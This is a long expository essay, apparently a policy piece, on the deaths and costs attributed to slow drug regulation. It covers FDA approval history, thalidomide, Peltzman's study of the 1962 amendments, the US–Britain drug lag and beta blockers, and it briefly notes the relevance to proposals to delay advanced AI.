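# The unseen costs of regulatory delay: evidence from medicine and energy, and its bearing on deferring advanced AI

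## How caution can cost lives that nobody counts

In most rich countries a company may not sell a new medicine until a government agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, has judged it safe and effective. The years of testing and review protect patients from harmful and useless drugs, but they also delay good ones, and some patients die of diseases that those drugs would have treated. Since the early 1970s economists and physicians have tried to estimate how many deaths such delays cause, first in American drug approval and later in vaccines and nuclear power. The same question arises over proposals to slow or postpone advanced artificial intelligence, since postponing a technology that might cure diseases would also postpone any cures.

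Around 1990, Sam Kazman, a lawyer and critic of the FDA, asked in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* how many people died yesterday waiting for a newly approved drug that will start saving lives tomorrow. By "yesterday" he meant the two to three years that the FDA then took to decide on an application.

### Two errors, and who notices them

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake. It can approve a product that is harmful or useless, which is a wrongful approval (a type I error in statistics), or it can delay or reject one that is safe and effective, which is a wrongful delay (a type II error). Evidence about a new drug is always incomplete, so no agency can rule out both. Demanding more evidence makes wrongful approvals less likely but makes patients wait longer for every good drug.

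In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, the economists Daniel Klein and Alex Tabarrok use an invented boy, Tommy, to explain why the public sees only one of these errors. If a new drug's side effects make Tommy gravely ill, television crews film him in hospital, reporters interview his parents, and the officials who approved the drug take some of the blame. If Tommy dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctor probably never learn that the drug exists. Even a statistician who knows about the drug cannot identify him as a victim of the delay. Suppose a drug prevents one in five deaths from a disease. If it had been on sale last year, a fifth of the people who died of that disease would be alive, but nobody can tell which of them would have survived.

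Tabarrok calls the people who died because a treatment came late, or never came, the "invisible graveyard". In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), he argues that officials delay because they suffer more for approving a bad drug than for failing to approve a good one. Klein and Tabarrok quote an example from Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s, his team was ready to recommend approval of genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

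The best-known testimony comes from Alexander Schmidt, FDA commissioner from 1973 to 1976, who said he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a new drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too many to count. (Kazman takes the remark from a 1983 book by the economists Henry Grabowski and John Vernon.) Schmidt's testimony about Congress is more credible because he also pushed back when companies accused the agency of causing delay, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, which holds his papers. The pattern continued after he left office. In 2005, after the recall of the painkiller Vioxx, senators opened hearings at which Edward Kennedy complained that safety checks had not kept pace with the money for faster approval, as Psychiatric News' *FDA Officials Divided Over Need for Policy Change* reports.

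### Pressure to approve

Officials also hear from people who want a drug approved. In "Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval" (2002), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter compared review times across drugs while controlling for clinical factors. The FDA reviewed a drug faster when the richest organisation representing the disease it treated had more money, and when the media covered that disease more. Which party held Congress or the presidency made no visible difference. Carpenter later said in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that as a deadline nears, investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in, and the agency fears that missing it will hurt its reputation.

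Schmidt's description of Congress is now out of date. In February 2026 a Senate committee held a hearing titled "From Regulator to Roadblock" (Kennedy, *Testimony of Annie Kennedy*, 2026). Families sat in the gallery with photographs of their relatives (Goodwin, *US Senate Probes FDA Bureaucracy vs. Innovation*, 2026). In March Senator Ron Johnson opened an investigation into the FDA's refusals of treatments for rare diseases. One case that angered him involved a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder. According to BioSpace's *Senator Ron Johnson Launches Investigation Into FDA Rare Disease Rejections*, the manufacturer, uniQure, had reported that the therapy slowed the disease by 75 percent over three years, compared with records of untreated patients. The FDA wanted a new trial in which some patients would undergo sham surgery. A senior FDA official called the therapy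 a failed product and said an earlier study of it was negative (Bloomberg, *UniQure Huntington Drug a Failed Product, FDA Official Says*, 2026). In October the FDA released a new plan for reviewing rare-disease drugs (Jensen, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, 2026).

So Congress does investigate refusals. But the families in that gallery knew which drugs they were waiting for and had organisations to speak for them. When no company has developed a drug for a condition, there is no refusal for Congress to investigate. Carpenter's result supports this distinction, since it implies longer waits for diseases with poor advocates and little press. Kazman himself treats AIDS, whose patients organised, as the exception to his argument. Tabarrok has noted on his blog Marginal Revolution that the FDA's divisions differ widely in how fast they work, which a single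 agency-wide fear of blame would not explain. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Schmidt's remark is usually used to support, namely that delay does officials little harm where nobody is in a position to complain.

Some critics think the pressure to approve drugs already does harm. Two of them argue in Proto (2017) that companies use patients' emotional stories to win hasty approval for drugs of doubtful value. Patient groups deny that they are pawns of industry.

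### How American drug approval came about

Before 1938 a company could sell a drug in the United States without testing it. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of the anti-infective sulfanilamide, dissolved in a chemical related to antifreeze. The company had checked the mixture's taste and colour but not its safety. It killed 107 people, many of them children, according to Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not act on an application within 60 days, the application took effect automatically.

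In September 1960 one of these applications went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined the FDA about a month before. It was for thalidomide, a German sedative on sale in more than 40 countries, which pregnant women also took for morning sickness. The agency's historian John Swann tells the story in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Kelsey found the evidence closer to testimonials than to clinical research, saw no data on long-term toxicity, and sent the application back as incomplete. The American licensee, Merrell, appealed to her superiors, but they backed her. Early in 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that the drug might damage nerves in the limbs. Having studied how drugs cross the placenta, she asked for proof that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. Late that year a doctor in Germany and another in Australia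 independently traced clusters of severe limb defects in newborns to the drug.

Swann estimates that thalidomide caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide, plus an unknown number of stillbirths. About 17 of the cases were in the United States. In roughly seven of these, the parents had brought the drug from abroad. The other ten or so came from what Merrell called an investigation, in which more than 1,000 doctors gave the drug to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, over 600 of them pregnant.

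Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mostly about prices, but his bill had stalled. In July 1962 he and his staff leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*. That October Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies now had to provide substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled studies, that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA had to approve the drug before anyone could sell it. The agency also gained more control over trials, and researchers had to get their subjects' informed consent, with some exceptions.

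Critics find it odd that a safety disaster led to a rule about effectiveness. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that the 1962 law would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide births and has done more damage since. They have a point about the effectiveness rule, because the 1938 law had already kept thalidomide off the American market. But most of the American cases came from a loosely run trial, and the 1962 law tightened control of trials.

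The effectiveness rule targeted drugs that did not work. Outside experts reviewed the drugs that the FDA had admitted between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety, and the agency eventually judged about a third of them ineffective, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. Klein and Tabarrok also argue that wrongful approvals tend to correct themselves, because a bad drug produces sick patients, complaints and lawsuits, while a wrongful delay produces no such signals. That is true of a drug with conspicuous side effects, but someone who takes a useless drug and dies of the disease is as hard to identify as someone who died waiting for a delayed drug. Even so, the economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the rule had left consumers worse off on balance.

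### From laboratory to market

A new drug starts with laboratory and animal work, which takes six to seven years according to *The Drug Development and Approval Process*. Of every 5,000 compounds a company tests, about five look promising enough for it to ask the FDA's permission to try them in people. Human trials then run in three phases, after which the company submits its results. The lengths below are for 2011 to 2020 and come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*; the numbers of people come from Kazman.

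| Stage | Purpose | People | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Basic data on toxicity and side effects | Usually under 100, mostly healthy | 2.3 years |
| Phase II | Effectiveness, more on side effects | Several hundred | 3.6 years |
| Phase III | Detailed questions such as the best dose | Hundreds to thousands | 3.3 years |
| Review | FDA decides on the application | None | 1.3 years |

Review time, from the company's application to the regulator's decision, makes up about an eighth of the ten and a half years between the start of human trials and approval. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports that the median review time fell from 26.6 months between 1980 and 1992, when companies began paying fees for reviews, to 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022.

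How much of the wait is the regulator's fault depends on how the wait divides between testing and review. During review, the agency has a finished application and the law forbids the company to sell the drug. Testing time is harder to assign because, as Kazman accepts, companies would do much of the testing without any law, and nobody knows exactly how much. An estimate that counts only review time therefore leaves out most of the wait, while one that counts all testing as delay blames the regulator for the time it takes to find out whether a drug works.

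### Putting a number on delay

Drug lag is how much later a drug reaches patients in one country than in another, or than it would have under lighter rules. Drug loss refers to the drugs that companies never develop or market because approval costs too much. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) attributes both to extra testing, which takes time and money. Lag is easier to measure because researchers can compare dates, whereas for drug loss they have to infer how many more drugs would have reached the market.

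Counting these lives requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened under a different rule. For a drug approved late, that might be approval on the date Britain approved it, a review half as long, or no review. The estimate also has to include what patients did in the meantime. In Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), Tabarrok accepts that a working substitute reduces the harm from delay, but he relays the economist Casey Mulligan's warning that substitutes may be unsafe and are often untested.

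Counting deaths treats a child and a ninety-year-old alike, so many studies count life-years instead. A life-year is one year of life for one person, so a drug that gives 1,000 people five more years each saves 5,000 life-years. Economists often then put a dollar value on the total. In a calculation quoted by Econlib, each life-year is worth $100,000 and the loss is $89 billion for each year's group of patients. If that loss recurs every year, grows by 1 percent a year with the number of patients, and counts for 5 percent less with each year it lies in the future, the total is 89 ÷ (0.05 − 0.01), or about $2.2 trillion. Such totals are very uncertain, and the 95 percent confidence interval for this one runs from $170 billion to $4.2 trillion.

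The value of a statistical life is the money value of preventing one death, and economists infer it from what people pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life for that group is $10 million.

The simplest estimate of the cost of delay needs none of this:

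lives lost = lives the drug saves per year × years of delay

Kazman estimates how many people died because the FDA was slow to approve streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots in the arteries of heart attack patients. American hospitals admitted about 700,000 such patients a year at the time, and 9 percent of them, or 63,000, died there. Streptokinase cut these deaths by 18 percent, which would have saved about 11,000 lives a year. The FDA took two years over the application, so Kazman attributes 22,000 deaths to the delay. Using the same method, he attributes 8,000 to 15,000 deaths to the delay in approving the ulcer drug misoprostol.

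Kazman has a good answer to the objection that doctors take up new drugs slowly. Delay postpones the whole rise in use, so doctors reach each level later than they otherwise would. Over time, the loss equals the length of the delay multiplied by the lives the drug saves per year once its use has levelled off. But the calculation must use the actual level of use, and the figure of 11,000 lives a year assumes that every heart attack patient in hospital gets the drug. If half of them do, the loss from a two-year delay falls from 22,000 lives to 11,000. The calculation also compares a two-year review with no review at all. If the comparison is with a one-year review instead, the loss halves again, to 5,500.

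The choice of drugs raises a harder problem, because streptokinase worked, but officials reviewing a new application do not yet know whether the drug does. The rule that delayed streptokinase also rightly delayed other drugs, and a full account would subtract the deaths it prevented from those it caused. The simple sum can be tested against beta blockers, AIDS drugs, COVID-19 vaccines and nuclear power stations, though the evidence on how many people would have benefited, and how soon, varies widely between them.

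## The 1962 drug amendments and Peltzman's cost-benefit study

Multiplying the lives a drug saves per year by the years of delay leaves out drug loss, the drugs that companies never bring to market. In the early 1970s Sam Peltzman, an economist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure what the Kefauver-Harris amendments had cost consumers, including the cost of these missing drugs. He released the work as a paper in 1972, an article in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1973 and a short book in 1974. Reason's *Trends* (1973) reports that the economist Milton Friedman discussed it in *Newsweek* in January 1973 and suggested that perhaps the country should abolish the FDA.

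The amendments made new drugs more expensive to develop. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* gives the example of Parke-Davis, which sent the FDA 430 pages about a drug it launched in 1958, 12,370 pages about a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 about an anaesthetic in 1968. A company has to pay for this work before it sells the drug, so drugs with small expected sales, such as treatments for rare diseases, become unprofitable first. Some companies stopped introducing new drugs. Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* counts 51 firms that introduced at least one new chemical entity (a drug whose active ingredient nobody had marketed before) in the United States between 1957 and 1961, but only 23 between 1967 and 1971. The number in Britain hardly changed during the 1960s.

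### Forecasting the missing drugs

Peltzman first estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments. He assumed that companies develop drugs in response to demand, after a lag, and measured demand using figures such as the number of prescriptions outside hospitals and spending on doctors' services. He fitted this relationship to data from 1948 to 1962, then used demand figures for later years to forecast the number of new drugs.

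Peltzman estimated that companies would have introduced about 41 new chemical entities a year if Congress had not passed the amendments. They actually introduced about 16, and he attributed the whole gap of 25 drugs a year, some 60 percent of his estimate, to the amendments. Econlib's figure of 43 and Peltzman's own count of 42 a year for 1951 to 1962 are averages for the years before the law. As a check, he looked at Britain and found that American introductions had fallen 54 percent relative to British ones, according to Casey Mulligan's working paper *Peltzman Revisited* (2021).

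### What a missing drug is worth

Peltzman valued the missing drugs using consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would pay for something and what they do pay. Suppose a new drug costs $5 a course, and five patients would pay at most $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 for it. The first three buy it. They spend $15 on something worth $24 to them, so their surplus is $9. If the drug never reaches the market, they lose $9 rather than $24, because they still have the $15 to spend on other things.

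Now suppose exaggerated advertising leads each patient to overvalue the drug by $4, so all five buy it. The last two pay $5 each for a drug worth $4 and $2 to them, losing $4 between them. A rule that only stopped the exaggeration would save that $4, while keeping the drug off the market would save it too but cost the first three patients the $9 they gain from it.

Peltzman made this calculation for all new drugs together. He used data on prices and sales to estimate demand curves for new drugs before and after the amendments. A demand curve shows the quantity that patients would buy at each price. The later curve was lower, and he estimated the surplus that patients had lost as the area between the two curves, above the price. He attributed part of the drop to missing drugs and part to missing information, since the amendments also restricted companies' advertising claims.

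### Whether the missing drugs worked

Congress meant the amendments to keep some drugs off the market, so having fewer new drugs is not a loss in itself. If all 25 missing drugs were useless, patients were better off without them.

Peltzman used sales figures to look for ineffective drugs. In the example above, sales of the oversold drug drop from five courses to three once patients and doctors learn its real value. So he compared demand for new drugs shortly after launch with demand four years later. Before 1962 he found little difference and concluded that patients had wasted little money on drugs that did not work. He found much the same pattern after 1962, although the FDA was by then certifying that each drug was effective.

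He also used evaluations by medical experts, including the American Medical Association. These suggested that at most about 10 percent of new chemical entities were ineffective before 1962, and that the proportion stayed roughly the same afterwards. Grabowski adds, using Peltzman's data, that the average new drug accounted for about 0.1 percent of all prescriptions in both periods. If the FDA had mainly screened out poor drugs, the drugs approved after 1962 should have sold better on average.

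Peltzman's figure of ten percent is well below the third of older drugs that the FDA eventually judged ineffective, but the FDA reviewed all kinds of products, while his figure covers only new chemical entities. Even the higher figure would not explain the decline. If a third of the 41 drugs introduced each year had been ineffective and the law had removed only those, companies would still have introduced about 27 a year instead of 16.

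In reply, FDA officials told the Senate in 1973 that the rate of truly important new drugs had been fairly stable for 22 years. But the agency's judgment of which drugs were important kept changing. Grabowski prints four of its assessments, made between 1971 and 1974, which list 21, 8, 9 and 4 important drugs among those introduced in 1959. The 1974 list supports the FDA's claim, with an average of a little over four important drugs a year both for 1955 to 1962 and for 1963 to 1970. On the 1971 list, the average drops from 14.5 a year in the first period to about nine in the second.

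### The net loss

Peltzman's 1974 book gives these annual figures, in the dollars of the time.

| Effect on consumers | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Benefits lost because fewer new drugs appeared | $300–400 million loss |
| Higher prices for existing drugs | $50 million loss |
| Less waste on ineffective drugs | Under $100 million gain |
| Net effect | $250–350 million loss |

The second line comes from a simple regression. When new drugs' share of the market fell by 1 percent, the prices of existing drugs rose by 0.13 percent, presumably because those drugs faced less competition.

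Most of the other figures people cite are versions of this estimate. In the 1972 working paper, Peltzman put the net loss at $250 million to $500 million a year, or 5 to 10 percent of what Americans spent on drugs, according to Reason. The abstract of the 1973 article gives only the percentage, comparing the loss to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. In the book, Peltzman narrowed the range to the one in the table, about 6 percent of sales. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, quotes costs of $350 million to $450 million against benefits of $100 million. The cost figure is the sum of the two losses, before subtracting the gain. He also mentions two amounts that Peltzman considered unmeasurable and left out of the main total: $200 million for delays to especially effective drugs, and less than $50 million for injuries that the stricter rules prevented.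 Including them would bring the net loss to between $400 million and $500 million.

Those last two amounts are little more than guesses, because breakthroughs and disasters are both rare and Peltzman reasoned from one example of each. He put the cost of delaying a drug like streptomycin, an antibiotic that treats tuberculosis, at about $1 billion, and the benefit of preventing a disaster like thalidomide through two more years of testing at about $100 million. He thought the first event at least as likely as the second. An FDA witness answered in the Senate that he did not know what dollar value to put on a child born without arms or legs. Seidman points out that one could compare the physical harm from drugs with the harm from not having them, without using dollar values. The FDA saw no point in that either, since it denied that regulation had kept any valuable drug from Americans.

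In a 1972 doctoral thesis, an earlier cost-benefit study, James Jondrow found that the amendments had a net benefit because patients saved more by not buying ineffective drugs than they paid for the extra research. He and Peltzman roughly agreed on how common ineffective drugs had been. But Jondrow left out the value of the drugs that never appeared, which is the largest item in Peltzman's account. Their disagreement is therefore about whether the law kept those drugs from appearing and what they were worth.

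### Did the law cause the decline?

Peltzman's forecast depends on demand alone. If anything else reduced the flow of new drugs after 1962, his method blames the amendments for it.

Donald Kennedy, who ran the FDA in the late 1970s, objected that the decline in new drugs began some months before the amendments took effect and that other countries had one too. Gieringer, although a critic of the agency, accepts both facts and says it is unclear how much of the slowdown regulation caused. On timing, Peltzman's model already allowed for changes in demand, and it showed that the link between demand and new drugs changed around 1962. This addresses a gradual slowdown in demand but does not rule out some other shock in the same year.

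The decline in drug introductions abroad is weaker evidence against Peltzman than it looks. Britain, France and West Germany also tightened their rules after thalidomide, though less than the United States did. American firms made between 38 and 47 percent of prescription-drug sales in Britain, so a drug they abandoned because of the FDA would be missing there as well. The decline was also steeper in the United States. According to the foreword to Grabowski's study, American introductions fell from a little under half the worldwide rate before 1962 to little more than a fifth of it in the following decade.

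Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner, had another explanation. He thought that chemists had used up the easy discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s and that real progress now had to wait for advances in basic biology. In 1972 the economist Martin Baily tried to separate this effect from that of regulation. He related the number of new drugs per research dollar to whether the amendments were in force and to how many drugs companies had introduced in earlier years, a proxy for the opportunities already used up. Both appeared to matter. But when Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, extended his data, which ended in 1969, to 1974, the effect of past introductions almost disappeared. This makes Baily's measure unreliable but does not rule out Schmidt's explanation, which is hard to test by any method.

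The objection from thalidomide itself is harder to answer. Peter Temin, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that drug companies became more careful of their own accord, because the disaster had made the public demand safer drugs. Another economist, Stanley Lebergott, told a Senate subcommittee that doctors had also grown warier of prescribing new drugs, and that companies would have tried fewer adventurous ones even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing for the next couple of years". The disaster and the law came so close together that no study of American data from those years can easily tell their effects apart. (Temin was no defender of the FDA. Mulligan quotes him as wanting patients to have more choice than the agency allowed.)

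### Britain as a control

In 1978 Grabowski and colleagues tried to get round these problems by comparing the United States with Britain. British companies drew on the same science, so any shortage of good ideas would have affected them too. Thalidomide had harmed far more children in Britain, so any shock to doctors and companies should have been at least as great there. But Britain did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971, although it began reviewing new drugs for safety in 1963.

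For each country, they divided the number of new chemical entities discovered and marketed there by research spending about five years earlier.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

*New drugs per million dollars of research, in 1963 dollars.*

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the productivity of drug research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If everything except regulation affected the two countries equally, American productivity would have fallen about threefold even without the amendments, which account for the remaining factor of two.

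A regression on yearly American data gave a similar answer. Grabowski and colleagues assumed that without the amendments American productivity would have declined after 1960 at the British rate of 15 percent a year, and they measured how far it had dropped below that path. In this version the amendments multiplied the cost of a new drug by 2.3. In another they measured regulatory strictness by the FDA's average review time, which rose from 7 months before 1962 to 27 months after 1967, and the multiple was about 1.9. Across all versions it ranged from 1.8 to 2.3. They attribute more than a third of the total rise in the cost of a new drug over the decade to the amendments.

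They designed the comparison to err on the low side. It treats the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, although Britain had tightened its own rules somewhat and British companies also developed drugs with the American market in mind. The last row of the table also fits their account, since British productivity fell much faster than American productivity once Britain began to require proof of effectiveness. Other weaknesses could make the estimate too high. Their British figures begin in 1960, so the baseline covers only two years. The regression also counts all of 1962 as a year under the new law, which Congress passed only in October, so it attributes to the amendments any drop in the preceding months, the period Donald Kennedy was worried about.

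A rough calculation makes their result comparable with Peltzman's. If companies would have spent the same on research without the amendments, and the amendments multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, then without them there would have been 29 to 37 new drugs a year instead of 16. Peltzman's forecast was 41. By this calculation the amendments reduced the number of new drugs by 13 to 21 a year, compared with Peltzman's estimate of 25. The assumption about spending is a weak point, because Grabowski and colleagues measured only the cost of each drug. Stricter rules could also have discouraged companies from doing research, in which case the loss was larger.

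Steven Wiggins used only data from the 1970s and estimated, according to Gieringer, that regulation reduced the rate of new drug introductions by 60 percent. This matches Peltzman's percentage, though it describes a later period, when the FDA's demands had grown. The estimate is useful mainly because it does not depend on comparing the years before thalidomide with the years after.

### Sales as a measure of health

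The other half of Peltzman's study, the value of the missing drugs, has had less support. He valued drugs by what people paid for them. Gieringer objects that the link between a company's revenue and anyone's health is doubtful, since Americans once spent heavily on patent medicines that were worthless or harmful. Gieringer therefore made his own estimate in lives instead of dollars. Prescription drugs add a complication, Seidman notes, because the doctor chooses the drug but neither pays for it nor takes it, and much of what the doctor knows about it comes from the manufacturer.

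Senator Gaylord Nelson pressed this point when Peltzman appeared before his subcommittee in 1973. Nelson cited a drug that doctors prescribed often, though most experts thought they should hardly ever use it. Peltzman replied that sales don't determine a drug's scientific merit, but that a real advance ought to sell more than the average drug. This is a fair reply to the FDA's argument that only unimportant drugs had disappeared, because the market share of new drugs fell about as fast as their number. It does less to justify the dollar figures, which are valid only if sales show how much a drug is worth as well as whether anyone wants it.

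Nelson also demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug that was sold in Britain but unavailable in the United States, and told him that his case collapsed without one. Peltzman had mentioned two heart drugs, but he declined to argue pharmacology. The demand was a reasonable test of drug lag, which concerns drugs that Americans could not yet get. But Peltzman's estimate depended as much on drug loss, which concerns drugs that nobody had developed, and he could not have named those.

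McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) made a more technical criticism in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. (Nelson is the economist Richard Nelson, not the senator.) Peltzman had inferred from steady total sales that few buyers were disappointed. They replied that buyers do not all make the same mistake. When nobody certifies that a drug works, some doctors believe the advertising and prescribe the drug too often, while others are cautious and prescribe it too rarely. Suppose that in a drug's first year 100 trusting doctors write ten prescriptions each and 100 cautious doctors write two each, and that by the fourth year all of them have learned to write six. Total prescriptions are 1,200 in both years, so Peltzman's test would show no waste, even though all 200 doctors prescribed the wrong amount at first.

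According to Grabowski, Peltzman seemed to accept this in principle but maintained that it did not bias his main finding. Grabowski thought the valuation mattered less than the cause of the decline. If most of the earlier drugs worked, and the amendments more than halved the number of new drugs and more than doubled their development time, he expected the costs to exceed the benefits under almost any valuation.

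The amendments would break even if the benefits lost with the missing drugs were worth about $50 million a year, but Peltzman estimated $300 million to $400 million. If those benefits shrink in proportion to the number of missing drugs, the comparison with Britain still leaves a loss of $150 million to $330 million. The result is more vulnerable to error in his estimate of waste on ineffective drugs. The net loss would disappear if patients had wasted about four times as much as he estimated, and given the criticism by McGuire and colleagues, steady sales cannot rule this out. According to Seidman, an economist on the staff of a federal review panel concluded in the 1970s that the evidence did not allow a firm judgment on whether consumers had gained or lost overall.

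The evidence that regulation reduced the number of new drugs is much stronger. Peltzman, Baily, Grabowski and colleagues, and Wiggins used different methods and partly different data, and all found a substantial effect. Its size remains uncertain, but most estimates suggest a reduction of around half. None of these studies measured what the missing drugs would have done for patients, so we cannot tell from them how many people died because those drugs were unavailable.

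## The drug lag and the case of beta blockers

While Peltzman was estimating the loss of new drugs, William Wardell and Louis Lasagna, clinical pharmacologists at the University of Rochester, were measuring how far American patients lagged behind British patients in getting new drugs. Each man later estimated how many deaths the slow approval of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, had caused, and critics of the FDA still quote these estimates.

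### Britain and the United States compared

In *Regulation and Drug Development*, Wardell and Lasagna listed the 180 new drugs that companies launched in Britain or the United States between 1962 and 1971 in nine areas of medicine. By the end of 1971, 82 of them were on sale in both countries. Fourteen of these had reached both countries in the same year. Of the rest, 43 reached Britain first, by an average of 2.8 years, and 25 reached the United States first, by an average of 2.4 years. Across all 82 drugs, Britain's net lead averaged about nine months. The larger difference was in the other 98 drugs, which were on sale in only one country.

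| Type of drug | First in Britain | First in US | Only in Britain | Only in US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulation | 4 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Diuretics | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Respiratory | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Antibacterial and similar | 16 | 10 | 16 | 9 |
| Cancer | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Central nervous system | 10 | 6 | 16 | 6 |
| Anaesthetics | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Painkillers and similar | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
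| Stomach and gut | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 25 | 77 | 21 |

The two countries were roughly level in cancer drugs. By mid-1974 the gap in antibacterials had almost closed, but it remained wide in drugs for high blood pressure. Few American doctors knew about the drugs they lacked. When Wardell and Lasagna gave physicians at an American teaching hospital a list of twelve such drugs, the average respondent had heard of 1.6 of them.

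A country that gets more new drugs also gets more of their side effects. To see how much this mattered, Wardell and Lasagna reviewed reports of fatal drug reactions in New Zealand, where new drugs arrived in much the same pattern as in Britain. Of 93 deaths reported over four years, only about six involved a new drug without an older one that could also explain the reaction. Doctors report only the reactions they suspect, but they tend to be more suspicious of new drugs than of old ones.

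The book also contains an early estimate of deaths caused by the lack of a drug. Nitrazepam, a sleeping pill launched in Britain in 1965, was very rarely fatal in overdose. In the United States, sedatives and sleeping pills caused at least 3,700 accidental deaths in the roughly five years when Britain had approved a pill of this type and the FDA had not. Nitrazepam made up a third of sleeping-pill use in New Zealand, so Wardell and Lasagna estimated that a third of the American deaths were preventable, which would be about 1,200. This assumes that the people who died would have switched to the safer pill as readily as everyone else.

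### Did the missing drugs matter?

FDA officials came to accept that a lag existed but denied that it hurt anyone. According to Time's *The Drug Lag*, Alexander Schmidt, then the commissioner, said that other countries had "no significant therapeutic breakthroughs" that Americans lacked. Donald Kennedy, a later commissioner, likewise argued that many drugs available only abroad added little.

Counting drugs cannot settle this, because a tenth similar painkiller counts as much as the first good treatment for a disease. Kennedy's point holds for painkillers. By mid-1974 Britain had eight anti-inflammatory painkillers that the United States lacked, and Wardell and Lasagna themselves thought them all about equally effective. His point is harder to defend for other kinds of drugs. The United States was the 51st country to get rifampin, which many doctors considered the most important tuberculosis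 drug in about two decades. It was the 106th to approve co-trimoxazole, an antibacterial combination that had cured some infections after other drugs failed. Wardell adds in *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* that similar drugs are not exact substitutes. Two drugs that each help half of all patients could together help everyone if they help different halves.

*FDA Drug Approval* (1980), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, followed 132 applications that companies had submitted in 1975. By May 1979 the FDA had approved 69 of them, after an average of 20 months. The companies accounted for three of those months and the FDA for 17. The law set a limit of six months, which the agency met once. The 20-month average is probably too low, since it leaves out applications that were still waiting. In its 1979 testimony, GAO also gave the FDA's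 own average for applications approved in fiscal year 1978, which was 34 months because some had been waiting for years.

GAO also looked at 14 important new drugs and found that all but one had gone on sale in at least one foreign country before the United States. This is weak evidence of a lag, because GAO visited nine countries, and a country exactly as fast as nine others would be first with only about one drug in ten. Approval times are better evidence. They were considerably shorter in every country GAO visited except Sweden, although GAO had to rely on interviews because it had no right to see foreign agencies' files. The following year, GAO's *Speeding Up the Drug Review Process* (1981) described the FDA's efforts to speed up reviews as encouraging but slow. The lag lasted through the 1980s and reversed only after companies began paying fees for faster reviews.

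### Beta blockers and the tumour question

Beta blockers slow the heart and make it beat less forcefully. Doctors prescribe them for high blood pressure, for angina (chest pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart muscle) and after heart attacks. Propranolol, the first to reach American patients, went on sale in Britain in 1965. The FDA approved it in 1968, but only for certain irregular heartbeats and two uncommon conditions. The agency added angina in 1973 but had not added high blood pressure by 1975. GAO says that propranolol was available in Britain more than seven years earlier than in the United States, which makes sense only if it counted to the approval for high blood pressure.

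By June 1975, nearly a dozen newer beta blockers were on sale abroad, but none were on sale in the United States. The FDA suspected that they caused tumours in mice, so it temporarily halted large human trials of every beta blocker except propranolol and required long-term animal studies. Kennedy defended this policy in a 1978 article, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes. He wrote that some beta blockers did appear to be potential causes of tumours and that a great many patients would be taking them for a long time.

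Wardell and Lasagna had already objected that doctors routinely prescribed other drugs that cause tumours in animals, such as metronidazole, a treatment for a common vaginal infection. They also pointed out that far more people were taking the newer beta blockers abroad than any laboratory could test in animals. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because cancers can take decades to appear and these people had taken the drugs for a few years at most. But the FDA's halt covered trials in people who had just survived a heart attack as well as in people with mildly raised blood pressure. The risk of a distant cancer matters much less to the heart attack survivors, who may well die of another attack within two years.

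Beta blockers faced other obstacles besides tumours. Wardell reports that in 1977 FDA staff proposed that a company begin studies of a beta blocker for angina, high blood pressure and irregular heartbeat before the agency approved it for any of them. They also wanted two American trials even where foreign trials were already adequate. One reason for such rules was that the agency could not control how doctors used a drug once it was on sale. Wardell (1978), in *Controls of Drug Utilization*, recalls Schmidt describing some drugs as held to ransom because of doubts about how doctors would use them. Congress also pressed for caution. At hearings on the angina approval, a consultant claimed that all thirteen trials supporting it were flawed.

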